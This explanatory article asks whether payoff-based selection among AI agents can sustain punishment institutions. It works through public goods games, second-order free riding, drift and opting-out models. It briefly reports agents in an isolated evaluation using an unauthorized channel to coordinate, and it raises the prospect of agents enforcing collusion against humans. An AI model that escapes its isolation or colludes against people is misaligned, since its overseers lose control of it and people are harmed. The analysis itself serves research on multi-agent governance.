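# Can selection pressure on AI agent populations evolve stable sanctioning institutions?

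## What would a self-sustaining sanctioning institution among AI agents be?

A sanctioning institution is a standing arrangement, with rules and funding, that penalizes those who break a norm. Small communities that share a pasture, an irrigation system or a fishery sometimes create one by jointly hiring an enforcer. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) cites such cases as counterparts of the punishment funds in its mathematical model. AI agents, programs that pursue tasks and act with little supervision, now share resources too. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues) describes the tools, finite resources and decision rights that agents share as artificial commons, where free riding, over-extraction and costly enforcement can reappear.

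A sanctioning institution among AI agents is self-sustaining if the agents that enforce it keep their place in the population without outside help. Fines that an operator writes into a platform's code last as long as the operator maintains them. The harder case is enforcement that the agents supply out of their own earnings, in a population where developers or users copy the agents that earn more and drop those that earn less. This is an example of payoff-driven selection, which is any process that makes higher-earning strategies more common, whether by copying, reproduction or the removal of low earners.

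Punishment can deter free riders without sustaining itself. A large enough fine makes contributing the better choice for an agent that would otherwise shirk, but selection also acts on the agent that imposes the fine. If punishers give up some of their own payoff to enforce discipline that benefits everyone, they may earn less than neighbours who leave the punishing to them. Copying will then make punishers rarer, however well the fines work.

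Human institutions are an uncertain guide here because they rely on lasting identities and reputations. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) points out that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, which makes obligations and sanctions harder to enforce. Törnberg also stresses that institutions emerge through interaction as well as by design. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation found an unauthorized channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed shared conventions and a division of labour. This shows that agents can form conventions nobody designed, but not whether they would keep enforcing them when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

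### The public goods game

Most work on the problem uses the public goods game, in which contributions are multiplied and shared by the group, so that all gain if all contribute but each gains more by not contributing. With n players, player i's payoff is

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + a(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where e is the endowment, cᵢ is what player i contributes, and a is what every player gets back for each token in the pot. The game is a dilemma when a lies between 1/n and 1. A contributed token then returns less than one token to its giver and more than one to the group.

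In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a standard version of the public goods game with students around the world. Four players receive 20 tokens each, and every contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps the 20 tokens while the others contribute everything, the pot holds 60 and pays each player 0.4 × 60 = 24. The three contributors earn 24 each, and the player who contributed nothing earns 20 + 24 = 44. An agent that shares in the public good without contributing to it is called a free rider or defector. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave the same game to language models of various sizes, which allows direct comparison between people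 and AI agents.

Herrmann and colleagues also ran a version with peer punishment, in which players can pay to reduce each other's payoffs. After the game, each player sees the others' contributions and can assign each of them up to ten deduction points. A point costs the punisher one token and the target three. Four points cancel the gain from free riding by reducing the free rider's payoff from 44 to 32, the amount they would have earned by contributing. A contributor who pays for all four points alone ends with 20, the lowest payoff in the group. The table gives other cases under the same rules.

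| Situation | Free rider | Contributors | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | – | 32 each | 128 |
| One free rides, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 each | 116 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 each | – | 80 |
| One free rides, all three contributors spend 3 tokens on punishment | 17 | 21 each | 80 |
| One free rides, two contributors spend 3 tokens, the third spends nothing | 26 | 21, 21 and 24 | 92 |

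The third contributor in the last row is a second-order free rider, an agent that contributes to the public good but not to the cost of punishment. It earns 3 tokens more than each of the two punishers, the amount it saved by not punishing. Second-order punishment is the punishment of agents like this one for failing to support punishment.

In pool punishment, individuals pay in advance into a common fund that fines offenders. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to funding a police force, and peer punishment to taking the law into one's own hands. Members of the pool pay even in rounds with no offenders, but their payments show who supports enforcement before anyone has offended. Peer punishers look like any other contributor until there is someone to punish. Sigmund and colleagues' model also includes loners, which stay out of the game and take a fixed payoff.

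Punishers can also target those who contribute, which is called antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues classed a deduction as antisocial when the person punished had given at least as much as the punisher.

Researchers use the word "institution" inconsistently. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language model agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without. The group with sanctions is called the Sanctioning Institution, but each member decides individually whether to spend a token to take three from someone else. This is peer punishment within a group that agents choose to join. A pool with a fee and a fixed schedule of fines is closer to a standing arrangement.

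### How selection on payoff works

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which each agent carries a strategy and the strategies' frequencies change with their payoffs. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that the same mathematics can describe genetic evolution, in which successful types leave more offspring, or cultural evolution, in which agents copy whoever is doing better. Neither process requires an agent to analyse the game.

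A free rider earns 20 tokens more than its group-mates (44 to 24), but 12 more than it would have earned by contributing. When agents play in many randomly drawn groups and copy strategies based on average payoffs, the free rider's advantage is about 12 tokens whatever the others do, because contributing 20 tokens returns only 8 to the contributor.

The imitation rule turns such gaps into change. Two agents, i and j, come up at random, with average payoffs Pi and Pj. Agent i then adopts j's strategy with probability

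1/(1 + exp(−s(Pj − Pi)))

where s is the strength of imitation. At s = 0 the choice is a coin toss. With a gap of 12 tokens, a contributor who meets a free rider switches with probability 0.53 at s = 0.01 and 0.77 at s = 0.1, and almost certainly at s = 1. At low values of s agents often copy a worse strategy, so luck matters a good deal.

The Moran process reaches a similar result through birth and death. At each step, one agent reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. Fitness is usually 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff from the game and w sets how much that payoff affects fitness. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) contrasts the Moran process, which weighs all agents by fitness, with the imitation rule, which compares one pair directly and may leave both unchanged. Giving every agent a bonus of 100 tokens changes nothing under the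 imitation rule, which depends only on payoff differences, but in the Moran process it shrinks the free rider's proportional advantage and so weakens selection.

Copying alone can never bring back a strategy that has died out. Models therefore add mutation: with a small probability μ, an agent switches to some other strategy at random. What happens next is a question of invasion, the spread of a strategy that starts out rare in a population playing another. Traulsen and Hauert derive the probability that a single mutant's strategy takes over a population of N:

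ρ = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γₙ₋₁), with n = N

Here γⱼ is the probability that a mutant type with j members loses one, divided by the probability that it gains one. Under the imitation rule, γⱼ equals exp(−s × the mutants' payoff advantage). If mutants and residents earn the same payoff, their frequencies change only at random, which is called neutral drift. Every γⱼ is then 1 and ρ is 1/N, which is the baseline for judging how easily other mutants can invade. In the worked game with 100 agents and s = 0.1, a lone free rider among contributors takes over with a probability of about 0.7, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. A lone contributor among free riders has practically no chance of taking over.

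### Forms of selection on AI agents

With AI agents, the copying can be literal. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve language model agents play twelve rounds of a game in which donors give up resources and recipients receive double the amount. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This was repeated for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the break between generations could represent users abandoning an agent that does worse than its peers, or providers changing the prompt or model behind it.

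Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, removed low earners by bankruptcy. Twenty copies of one model, which differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions each agent receives), answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each replacement for a bankrupt agent received a mutated copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Where the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Where it charged for each token of text the agent produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The payment rule did not penalize correct answers, but short answers cost less and were usually wrong. An inclination to punish could likewise spread or vanish because the market selects for another trait that is correlated with it.

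Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which removal and copying ignored performance, a control that studies of evolving sanctions need. A language model rewrote the prompts, and such a rewriter tends to favor certain changes, unlike the random mutation in the models above. Accuracy in these control populations still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was large enough that someone comparing only accuracy before and after could attribute the rewriter's effect to selection.

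Developers also build selection into training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) described a method in which several networks learn in parallel. Periodically, a weak network copies the weights of a better one ("exploit") and then randomly changes its own training settings ("explore"). *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to groups of eight language models. A model in the bottom quarter has its settings changed if it lags moderately behind the best, and receives another model's weights if it lags badly. The models solve tasks separately and are scored on accuracy or task completion on a validation set, so no model can free ride on another. This method would select for or against punishing only if the score came from games that the models play together.

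Evolutionary search can act on written rules instead. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the rules of two factions, cooperators and free riders, and searched for versions that scored well for the faction using them. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) applied a similar search to one set of rules for a whole simulated society.

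### Learning within an agent, selection between agents

Reinforcement learning adjusts a single agent's parameters so that actions that led to reward become more likely, while selection changes which agents are in the population. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training by gradient descent to the development of one organism. It compares the decisions of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the evolution of a species. Either process can occur without the other. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had no memory and received no feedback, so none of them learned, yet the population adapted. A single agent might also learn to punish, without any copying, because its neighbours then behave better towards it.

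*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined both processes. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions and learned quickly by reinforcement. The agents played games in which they could give up 1 point to deduct 50 from another player. Evolution changed a second network more slowly, and this network gave each agent an extra, internal reward. In one version, all five players in a game shared the reward network. Selection of each policy network then depended on that player's own return, while selection of the shared reward network depended on the whole group's return.

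That difference is in the level of selection, meaning the unit whose score decides what is copied. The unit can be a single agent, a group, or a rule imposed on a whole population. In the worked game, a free rider earns 44 tokens, more than any contributor, so selection on single agents favours free riding. But its group earns 116 tokens in total, compared with 128 for a group of four contributors, so selection on groups favours contributing. The search over one constitution for a society selects at the highest level, where an individual agent cannot gain by dropping the rules. An enforcement rule that does well in that search may still fail once operators can copy agents one at a time.

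### Three tests

The first test is whether a sanctioning strategy can spread when it is rare. Suppose everyone free rides and earns 20, and a single agent appears that contributes its 20 tokens and spends one token on punishing each of the three other members of its group. It ends with 5 and they each end with 25, so no agent that imitates higher earners would copy it. A sanctioning strategy passes the test if some feature of the setting gives it a better chance of taking over a population of N agents than the 1/N chance of a neutral strategy, which has no payoff advantage or disadvantage.

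Second, the institution must persist once sanctions are in force, even as mutation keeps introducing other strategies. Some of these may earn more than the punishers and spread by selection. Others may earn the same and spread by drift. For example, when everyone contributes, a peer punisher and a contributor who would never punish both earn 32. A useful measure of persistence is the share of time the population spends with sanctions in force over a long run with mutation.

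The last test is whether the population's net payoff, after the costs of enforcement, is higher than it would be without the institution. High contributions don't guarantee this. In the fourth row of the table, three of the four players contribute everything and the free rider ends up worse off than they do, but the group's total is 80, the same as if nobody had contributed. Such punishment raises the net payoff only if it leads to later rounds that need little of it. The test also counts only the agents' own payoff, so a population that enforced a norm of collusion against humans could pass all three tests, even though, as Vallinder and Hughes note, people would not want agents to collude against them.

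A stable sanctioning institution does not necessarily give a population the highest average income. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, when punishers also fine those who do not pay for punishment, pool punishment replaces peer punishment and remains stable, but the population's average income is lower.

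## Why does selection on payoff wear punishment away?

Peer punishers can disappear under payoff-driven selection in two ways. While free riders are present, punishers earn less than contributors who leave the punishing to others. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. Once the free riders are gone, punishers and other contributors earn the same, and chance alone can remove the punishers.

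### What each strategy earns

The arithmetic is simplest in a variant of the public goods game in which the other members share each contribution and nothing returns to the giver. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, call it the Mutual Aid game. A contributor pays c, which the game multiplies by r. A punisher contributes too, then pays a fee γ for every defector in the group, and each defector loses a fine β to every punisher. In a group of m players, of whom D defect, C contribute without punishing and P punish, the payoffs are

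contributor: rc(C + P − 1)/(m − 1) − c

punisher: rc(C + P − 1)/(m − 1) − c − γD

defector: rc(C + P)/(m − 1) − βP

The contributor's payoff exceeds the punisher's by γD, the fee times the number of defectors. Neither the multiplier nor the fine affects this gap.

### Why established punishment can hold

An agent that switches from contributing to defecting saves c and loses a fine β to each punisher in its group. Defecting therefore lowers its payoff once the number of punishers exceeds c/β. With c = 1 and β = 0.7, c/β is about 1.4, so at least two punishers are needed. The table gives the figures for a group of five.

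| Punishers among the other four | Saved by defecting | Fines | Net gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.8 | −1.8 |

A punisher who switches to defecting faces one fewer punisher than a contributor who does. To deter everyone, a group therefore needs at least (c + β)/β punishers, as Zhang and colleagues note. Here that is 2.4, so a group needs three in practice.

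The same threshold effect appears in a whole population that forms groups of five at random. Suppose r is 3, the fee is 0.35 and the fine is 0.7. If everyone defects, everyone earns 0. A lone punisher in that population pays 1 to contribute and 1.4 to punish its four group-mates, and ends with −2.4. If everyone punishes, everyone earns 2. A lone defector then collects 3 from the others' contributions but pays 2.8 in fines, and ends with 0.2. Its group-mates drop to 0.9 each, still more than the defector.

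A population of punishers and defectors is therefore bistable, meaning it can settle in either of two states depending on where it starts. In this example, the two strategies earn the same on average when punishers make up 4/7 of the population (about 57%). Above that share, copying higher earners makes punishers more common, and below it they die out. Punishers lose the most from punishing when they are rare, because they have many defectors to punish and little help, and this loss falls towards zero as defectors disappear.

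Peer punishment can thus persist against defectors once it is common, but it can't spread when rare unless something else helps it get started, such as the option of staying out of the game.

### Drift

Contributors who never punish are a different threat. When everyone punishes and nobody defects, an agent that gives up punishing loses nothing, whereas any agent that changes strategy in a population of defectors does worse. *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) describes how neutral drift can then remove a large fraction of the punishers, which makes it easier for the next free riders to invade.

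In the worked example, a mixture of punishers and contributors keeps out rare defectors as long as punishers make up more than about 36% of the population. This threshold is lower than the 57% above because punishing a few defectors barely reduces the punishers' payoff. If drift takes the punishers below 36%, defectors earn more than contributors and their strategy spreads. Punishing each new defector lowers the punishers' payoff further relative to the contributors', so the remaining punishers disappear faster.

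A larger population does little to protect punishment from drift. Twice as many agents produce twice as many non-punishing mutants, but each has half the chance of taking over by drift. Drift can also turn a population of contributors back into punishers, but free riders can invade first. In the earlier worked game with 100 agents, a lone free rider among contributors takes over with a probability of about 0.7, compared with 0.01 for a lone punisher.

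Sasaki and colleagues point out that, ironically, cooperation may last better if a few free riders always remain, since they keep punishers distinguishable from non-punishers. With ordinary peer punishment, however, this difference puts punishers at a disadvantage, because punishing each remaining free rider reduces their payoff, a loss that contributors who don't punish avoid. The remaining free riders help only if someone also punishes the agents that fail to punish them.

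Even when selection erodes punishment, punishers can remain more common than contributors who don't punish. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, calculated how common each strategy is in the long run when payoffs only slightly influence copying and mutations are very rare. Punishers are always more common than non-punishing contributors if a group of either type gets the same return on its contributions. Their formulas give about 41% defectors, 31% punishers and 29% non-punishing contributors with 100 agents, groups of five, a contribution of 1, a multiplier of 3, a fine of 0.1, a fee of 0.01 and a selection strength of 0.01.

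Because mutation is rare, the population never holds more than two strategies at once, so punishers and contributors compete only when there is nobody to punish, and they tie. Punishers do better against defectors than contributors do, because the fine exceeds the fee. The calculation therefore leaves out the case that harms punishers most, when all three strategies are present. Even so, defectors are the largest group in this example.

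### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt his two models and ran them many more times and for far longer.

In the norms game, each of 20 agents has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with eight possible levels from 0 to 1. When an agent gets an opportunity to defect, it is told the chance that any given agent would see the defection, which is drawn at random between 0 and 1. It defects if its boldness is higher than that chance. The defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Each punishment makes the defector lose 9 points and the punisher lose 2.

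After four rounds, agents whose payoff is at least one standard deviation above average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Six bits encode each agent's traits, and each bit has a 1% chance of flipping during copying.

Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes, but concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed. Punishing lowers a vengeful agent's payoff, and no other agent shares that loss, so vengefulness falls. Boldness then rises because few agents punish it.

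Axelrod's metanorms game adds second-order punishment, which lets agents also punish anyone they see ignoring a defection. The punisher again loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. The norm became established in all five of his runs. After 100 generations, Galan and Izquierdo got the same result in almost all of their 1,000 runs, but the norm usually collapsed in the longer term.

Their analysis explains the delay. The metanorms game has a stable state in which everyone is fully vengeful and boldness is only 4/169, or about 2%. At that level agents defect only when they are almost certain not to be seen, so an agent that ignores a defection is almost certain not to be seen either. Long periods pass without any defection, and during them vengefulness drifts because it doesn't affect payoffs. If it has drifted low enough by the time defections return, selection pushes the population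 into the other stable state, where everyone defects and nobody punishes.

Galan and Izquierdo then changed one feature of the metanorms game at a time and ran each version for up to 200,000 generations.

| Change to the metanorms game | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | The norm collapses much sooner, and recovery is rarer |
| Cost and penalty of second-order punishment divided by 10 | The norm collapses quickly and stays collapsed |
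| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm holds in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | The norm collapses quickly, and the long-run chance of collapse is close to 1 |

The lower mutation rate makes punishment harder to sustain because vengefulness has longer to drift before mutations bring defections back. Choosing parents from random pairs adds noise, so vengefulness can drift further in a single generation. A greater temptation to defect helps sustain punishment because it keeps some defections coming. Agents that ignore those defections then get caught, which keeps vengefulness high.

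Axelrod's original penalties were also extreme. An agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but it could lose up to 171 from being punished for defecting and 3,078 from being punished for failing to punish.

These re-runs show that a norm that looks secure after ten generations, or even a hundred, may still collapse later. Vallinder and Hughes followed their language model agents for ten generations. The results also depend heavily on Axelrod's decision to let one trait control both kinds of punishment, which means an agent in this model cannot punish defectors while sparing agents who fail to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last in any version without this link, because agents that followed the norm and left enforcement to others would have the advantage.

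### The regress

If punishing defectors and punishing non-punishers are separate traits, second-order punishment has its own free-rider problem. An agent can contribute and punish defectors, but keep a higher payoff by not punishing non-punishers. Deterring this takes third-order punishment, which also lowers the punisher's payoff, so the same problem recurs at each higher order.

Drift also recurs at each level of punishment. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, note that second-order peer punishment can eliminate both defectors and non-punishing contributors. But once the defectors are gone, this punishment has no target, so non-punishing contributors can return by drift. A punishment fund that collects fees in advance avoids this problem.

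*Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) calculates how the incentive to stop punishing changes from one order of punishment to the next. In its model, agents in groups of N intend to contribute and punish, but mistakenly fail to with a small probability e. When nearly everyone contributes and punishes, a first-order punisher has about Ne mistaken defections to punish. Each punishment lowers its payoff by γ, so it earns about γNe less than a non-punisher. Second-order punishment is needed only when one agent mistakenly defects and another mistakenly fails to punish it, so it lowers the punisher's payoff by about γ(Ne)². At the i-th order, the reduction is about γ(Ne)ⁱ. In a group of 20 with an error rate of 1%, the reduction is 0.2γ at the first order, 0.04γ at the second and 0.008γ at the third.

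The payoff that punishers give up shrinks quickly at each higher order of punishment but never reaches zero, so copying based on payoffs alone never favours the highest order. When that order disappears, the one below it loses its protection and can disappear too, and this can continue down the orders until agents stop contributing.

In Henrich and Boyd's solution, agents give some weight α, between 0 and 1, to copying the most common behavior. Punishment at the i-th order is stable if α is greater than about (eγ/β)(Ne)ⁱ⁻¹. With the same group size and error rate, and a fee of half the fine, α must exceed about 0.5% at the first order, 0.1% at the second and 0.02% at the third. Once punishment is stable at the highest order, agents that fail to punish at the order below get fined, so punishing there earns a higher payoff than not punishing. The same then happens at each lower order. Without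 any punishment, α would have to exceed 50% to sustain contributions.

Conformity is separate from selection on payoff, so a developer who keeps or discards agents strictly by their earnings does not supply it. Henrich and Boyd also assume a very large population, in which chance plays no part. In a small population, chance could easily outweigh a conformist tendency of 0.02%. The payoff gaps are similarly small. With a fee of 1 and an imitation strength of 1, the third-order gap of 0.008 gives an agent only a 50.2% chance of copying the higher earner.

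### Punishment can stabilise anything

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson extended the regress indefinitely in a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Henrich and Boyd describe the approach as recursive, with punishers punishing defectors, those who fail to punish defectors, those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on. Because the series has no end, there is no highest order of punishment that an agent can safely skip.

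The incentives explain the words "or anything else" in the title. Suppose a rule requires each of m agents to perform an act that lowers its own payoff by k, and everyone fines every breach. An agent that breaks the rule saves k and loses β(m − 1), so it does better by obeying whenever β(m − 1) is greater than k, whether or not the act benefits anyone. With a fine of 0.7, five agents can enforce any act that lowers an agent's payoff by less than 2.8. They could make each other contribute 1 to a pot that triples it, which leaves each with 2, or throw 1 away, which leaves each with −1. An agent that refuses to fine someone for breaking the wasteful rule saves 0.35 and loses 2.1 in fines from the other three. Such an institution can therefore pass the test of persistence without leaving the population better off.

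The argument makes the demanding assumptions that punishers are already common and that agents can see who failed to punish as well as who broke the rule. The second assumption fails in Axelrod's metanorms game, because agents have few chances to show that they would enforce a norm when it is rarely broken. Henrich and Boyd also doubt that people punish at every level, and write that the infinite version "seems like a mathematical trick". A programmer could give software agents a rule to punish at every level in a single line of code, but the agents would still need reliable records of who had punished whom.

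In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) attribute the second-order problem to unrealistic features of the standard models and argue that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation. In the payoff formulas above, a fine makes a defector poorer but doesn't change its later behavior. If one fine instead made a defector contribute in every later round, a lone punisher in the example with groups of five would still end the first round with −2.4, but would then earn 2 in each round that followed. After two more rounds it would have 1.6, while agents in groups without a punisher would have 0.

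Its group-mates do even better, with 4.05 each, because they get the same later benefits without giving up any payoff to punish. As punishers spread, more non-punishers share a group with one, and the punishers' advantage over the rest of the population disappears. This fits a result that Henrich and Boyd attribute to the 1992 paper, that when punishers gain more from punishing than they lose, punishment can increase at first but cannot go beyond a modest frequency.

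## How can punishers spread when they start out rare?

A lone punisher among free riders has to punish everyone else in its group, so it ends up poorer than the agents it punishes. Researchers have proposed that punishers can get past this stage if agents can leave the game, if punishers wait to punish until enough of them are present, or if groups compete with each other.

### Opting out

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) lets agents opt out of a public goods game. The model draws five agents at random from a population of 100 and offers each a place in the game. Agents that join either contribute 1 or defect. The contributions are tripled and divided equally among everyone who joined. Each punisher then loses 0.3 for every defector in the group, and each defector loses 1 for every punisher. Agents that stay out, called loners, receive 1. If only one agent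 joins, it also receives 1, because the game needs at least two players.

The loner payoff σ has to satisfy

0 < σ < (r − 1)c

where r is the multiplier and c the contribution. The lower limit is what participants earn if they all defect, and the upper limit is what they earn if they all contribute. Here the limits are 0 and 2.

When mutation is rare, each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so most of the time almost all agents play the same strategy. The table gives the probability that a single agent with a new strategy takes over the population. A neutral strategy would take over with probability 0.01.

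| Population | New strategy | Chance of taking over | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Loner | 0.25 | A loner earns 1 and defectors earn 0 |
| Loners | Contributor | 0.07 | Two contributors who meet earn 2 each |
| Loners | Punisher | 0.07 | Two punishers who meet also earn 2 each |
| Contributors | Defector | 0.08 | A defector shares the pot without paying |
| Punishers | Contributor | 0.01 | Drift, since nobody needs punishing |

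If everyone defects, the pot is empty, so agents earn more by staying out and loners spread. Once nearly everyone stays out, the first agent to contribute usually finds no partner and earns 1 like the rest. When a second contributor appears and the two meet, they put a total of 2 into the pot, share 6 and gain 2 each after subtracting their contributions. Other agents then copy them.

Contributing raises a participant's own payoff at this point because the groups are small. In a group of S participants, a contributor gets back r/S of each token it gives, which is 1.5 tokens in a group of two. As contributors spread, groups fill up. In a group of five, a contributor gets back only 0.6 of each token, so contributing lowers its payoff, the dilemma returns, and defectors take over again. Without punishers, the population repeats this cycle indefinitely.

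Punishers can enter the cycle when loners are common. They have nobody to punish then, so they earn as much as contributors and are just as likely to take over. Once punishers take over, defectors can't invade until the population drifts from punishers to contributors, which is slow. If defectors then return, loners displace them and punishers get another chance.

Hauert and colleagues calculated how much time the population spends in each state. The last column gives the average payoff derived from their figures, using payoffs of 2 for contributors and punishers, 1 for loners and 0 for defectors.

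| Version of the game | Punishers | Contributors | Loners | Defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, with punishers | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Optional, punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Optional, no punishers | – | 39% | 48% | 13% | 1.3 |
| Compulsory, with punishers | 0% | 0% | – | 100% | 0 |

In this model, the option to leave helps punishers on all three tests. They spread when rare, punishment is in force most of the time, and the population earns more than it would without them. When participation is compulsory, punishment almost never gets started. In Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment*, Karl Sigmund, one of the paper's five authors, compared the model to a game between cops and robbers that the robbers win if the activity is compulsory and the cops win if it is optional.

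In compulsory games, punishers fail to prevail when mutation is rare, but they can at high mutation rates. Hauert and colleagues attribute their success at high rates to a steady supply of new defectors, which keeps punishers active and stops contributors who don't punish from undermining them.

Punishing loners backfires because punishers in a population of loners must then punish nearly everyone, which lowers their own payoff, just as it would among defectors. Their chance of taking over from loners falls from 0.07 to 0.005, below that of a neutral strategy. Second-order punishment makes little difference because it requires punishers, contributors and defectors to be present together, which seldom happens when mutation is rare.

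In *When Does Optional Participation Allow the Evolution of Cooperation?* (2009), the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd argue that this result depends on special assumptions about payoffs, including that agents who leave also give up the benefits. That holds for cattle raiders, who can keep the stolen herd from those who stayed at home, but not for a village that fights off an army, because the defense protects everyone in it.

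Loners must also earn more than defectors when nobody contributes. They won't if defectors can do the same solitary work and still take a share of what others produce. Loners then never displace defectors, so the cycle stops at its first step.

The last assumption is that small groups are as productive per member as large ones. In the model, each contributor earns 2 whether the group has two contributors or five. If the project needed four contributors to produce anything, the first two loners to form a group would each lose their contribution and end with −1. Nobody would copy them, and the population would remain loners. Forts and irrigation works are closer to this case than to the model.

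Loners may also help or harm the public good they stay out of. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) adds these effects to a similar model. Punishers can dominate at a lower multiplier if loners help the public good, but need a higher one if loners harm it.

The option to leave can also make light penalties effective. *The take it or leave it option* (2012) finds that even modest penalties imposed by an institution end the cycle in which contributors, defectors and loners replace one another, and contributors take over permanently.

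### Waiting for a quorum

Punishers can also avoid the early losses by waiting to punish until enough others are willing to join them. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, modelled agents that signal their willingness to punish and act only if enough others signal too. They argue that this is closer to how people punish, since ethnographic studies describe gossip and discussion before a group acts against an offender.

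Their standard case has groups of 18 that stay together for 25 rounds on average. Each contribution produces a benefit of 2 or 4 times its cost, depending on the version, which all 18 members share equally. At the start, punishers signal, which costs 1.5 times as much as contributing. If the number of signals reaches the quorum, punishers contribute and then punish anyone who did not; otherwise they defect and punish nobody. Non-punishers never signal. They defect until punished, then contribute as long as they expect punishment for defecting. Agents that intend to contribute fail to do so 10% of the time.

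A punished agent loses 1.5. When there are P punishers, each loses 1.5/P² per offender, which is 1.5 for a lone punisher, 0.375 for each of two and about 0.09 for each of four. The loss falls steeply because a large group can punish one offender at little risk.

The next table gives the expected payoffs over the whole interaction when a contribution produces a benefit of 2.

| Situation | Each punisher | Each non-punisher |
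|---|---|---|
| Too few signals for a quorum | −1.5 | 0 |
| A quorum of two, exactly met | −5.7 | 16.7 |
| A quorum of four, exactly met | 10.7 | 16.9 |

Two punishers can't recover what they lose by punishing 16 defectors in the first round. Four can, because each loses much less and the whole group contributes in most later rounds. Non-punishers in the same group still get a higher payoff, 16.9. But if one of the four stopped punishing, the group would be one short of its quorum and everyone would stop contributing. When a group has exactly four punishers, each therefore does better by continuing to punish.

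In a group with five or more punishers, any one of them could earn more by no longer punishing, so punishers never take over the whole population. They settle at a frequency where their gains in groups that just meet the quorum balance their losses in other groups.

Waiting for a quorum makes a rare punisher's loss small but doesn't eliminate it. In a randomly formed group, a rare punisher is almost always the only one, so it loses 1.5 by signaling and gains nothing in return. If it punished all 17 group-mates by itself, it would lose 25.5, not counting the signal. Even the smaller loss keeps rare punishers from spreading when groups form at random.

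Boyd, Gintis and Bowles therefore add a small amount of assortment, so punishers meet other punishers more often than chance would predict. They set it at 0.07, a rough estimate of average relatedness within human foraging groups. If each of a punisher's 17 group-mates has a 7% chance of being a punisher too, a quorum of four forms about 11% of the time.

Whether that is enough depends on the benefit from contributing. If a contribution produces 4, each of four punishers earns about 54 when the quorum forms. Averaged over all groups, this gain is about 6, compared with an expected loss of 1.3 from signaling when no quorum forms. If a contribution produces 2, the expected gain is only about 1.2, slightly less than the loss. These estimates agree with the paper's results, in which rare punishers invade with a quorum of two to four at the higher benefit but can't invade at the lower one, whatever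 the quorum.

Once established, this arrangement raises average payoffs. Groups with a quorum of four achieve about two thirds of the gain they could get with higher quorums. Selection can't replace lower quorums with higher ones, though, because a rare agent that waits for more support is again usually the only one in its group doing so.

Signals that barely reduced an agent's payoff would undermine the scheme, because an agent could signal, help to trigger punishment and then leave the punishing to others. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles therefore set the reduction large enough that agents gain nothing by doing this. Second-order free riders, which contribute when they see enough signals but never punish, do less damage here than in the models of the previous section. They replace the ordinary non-punishers, while punishers remain about as common as before because groups still need them to reach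 the quorum.

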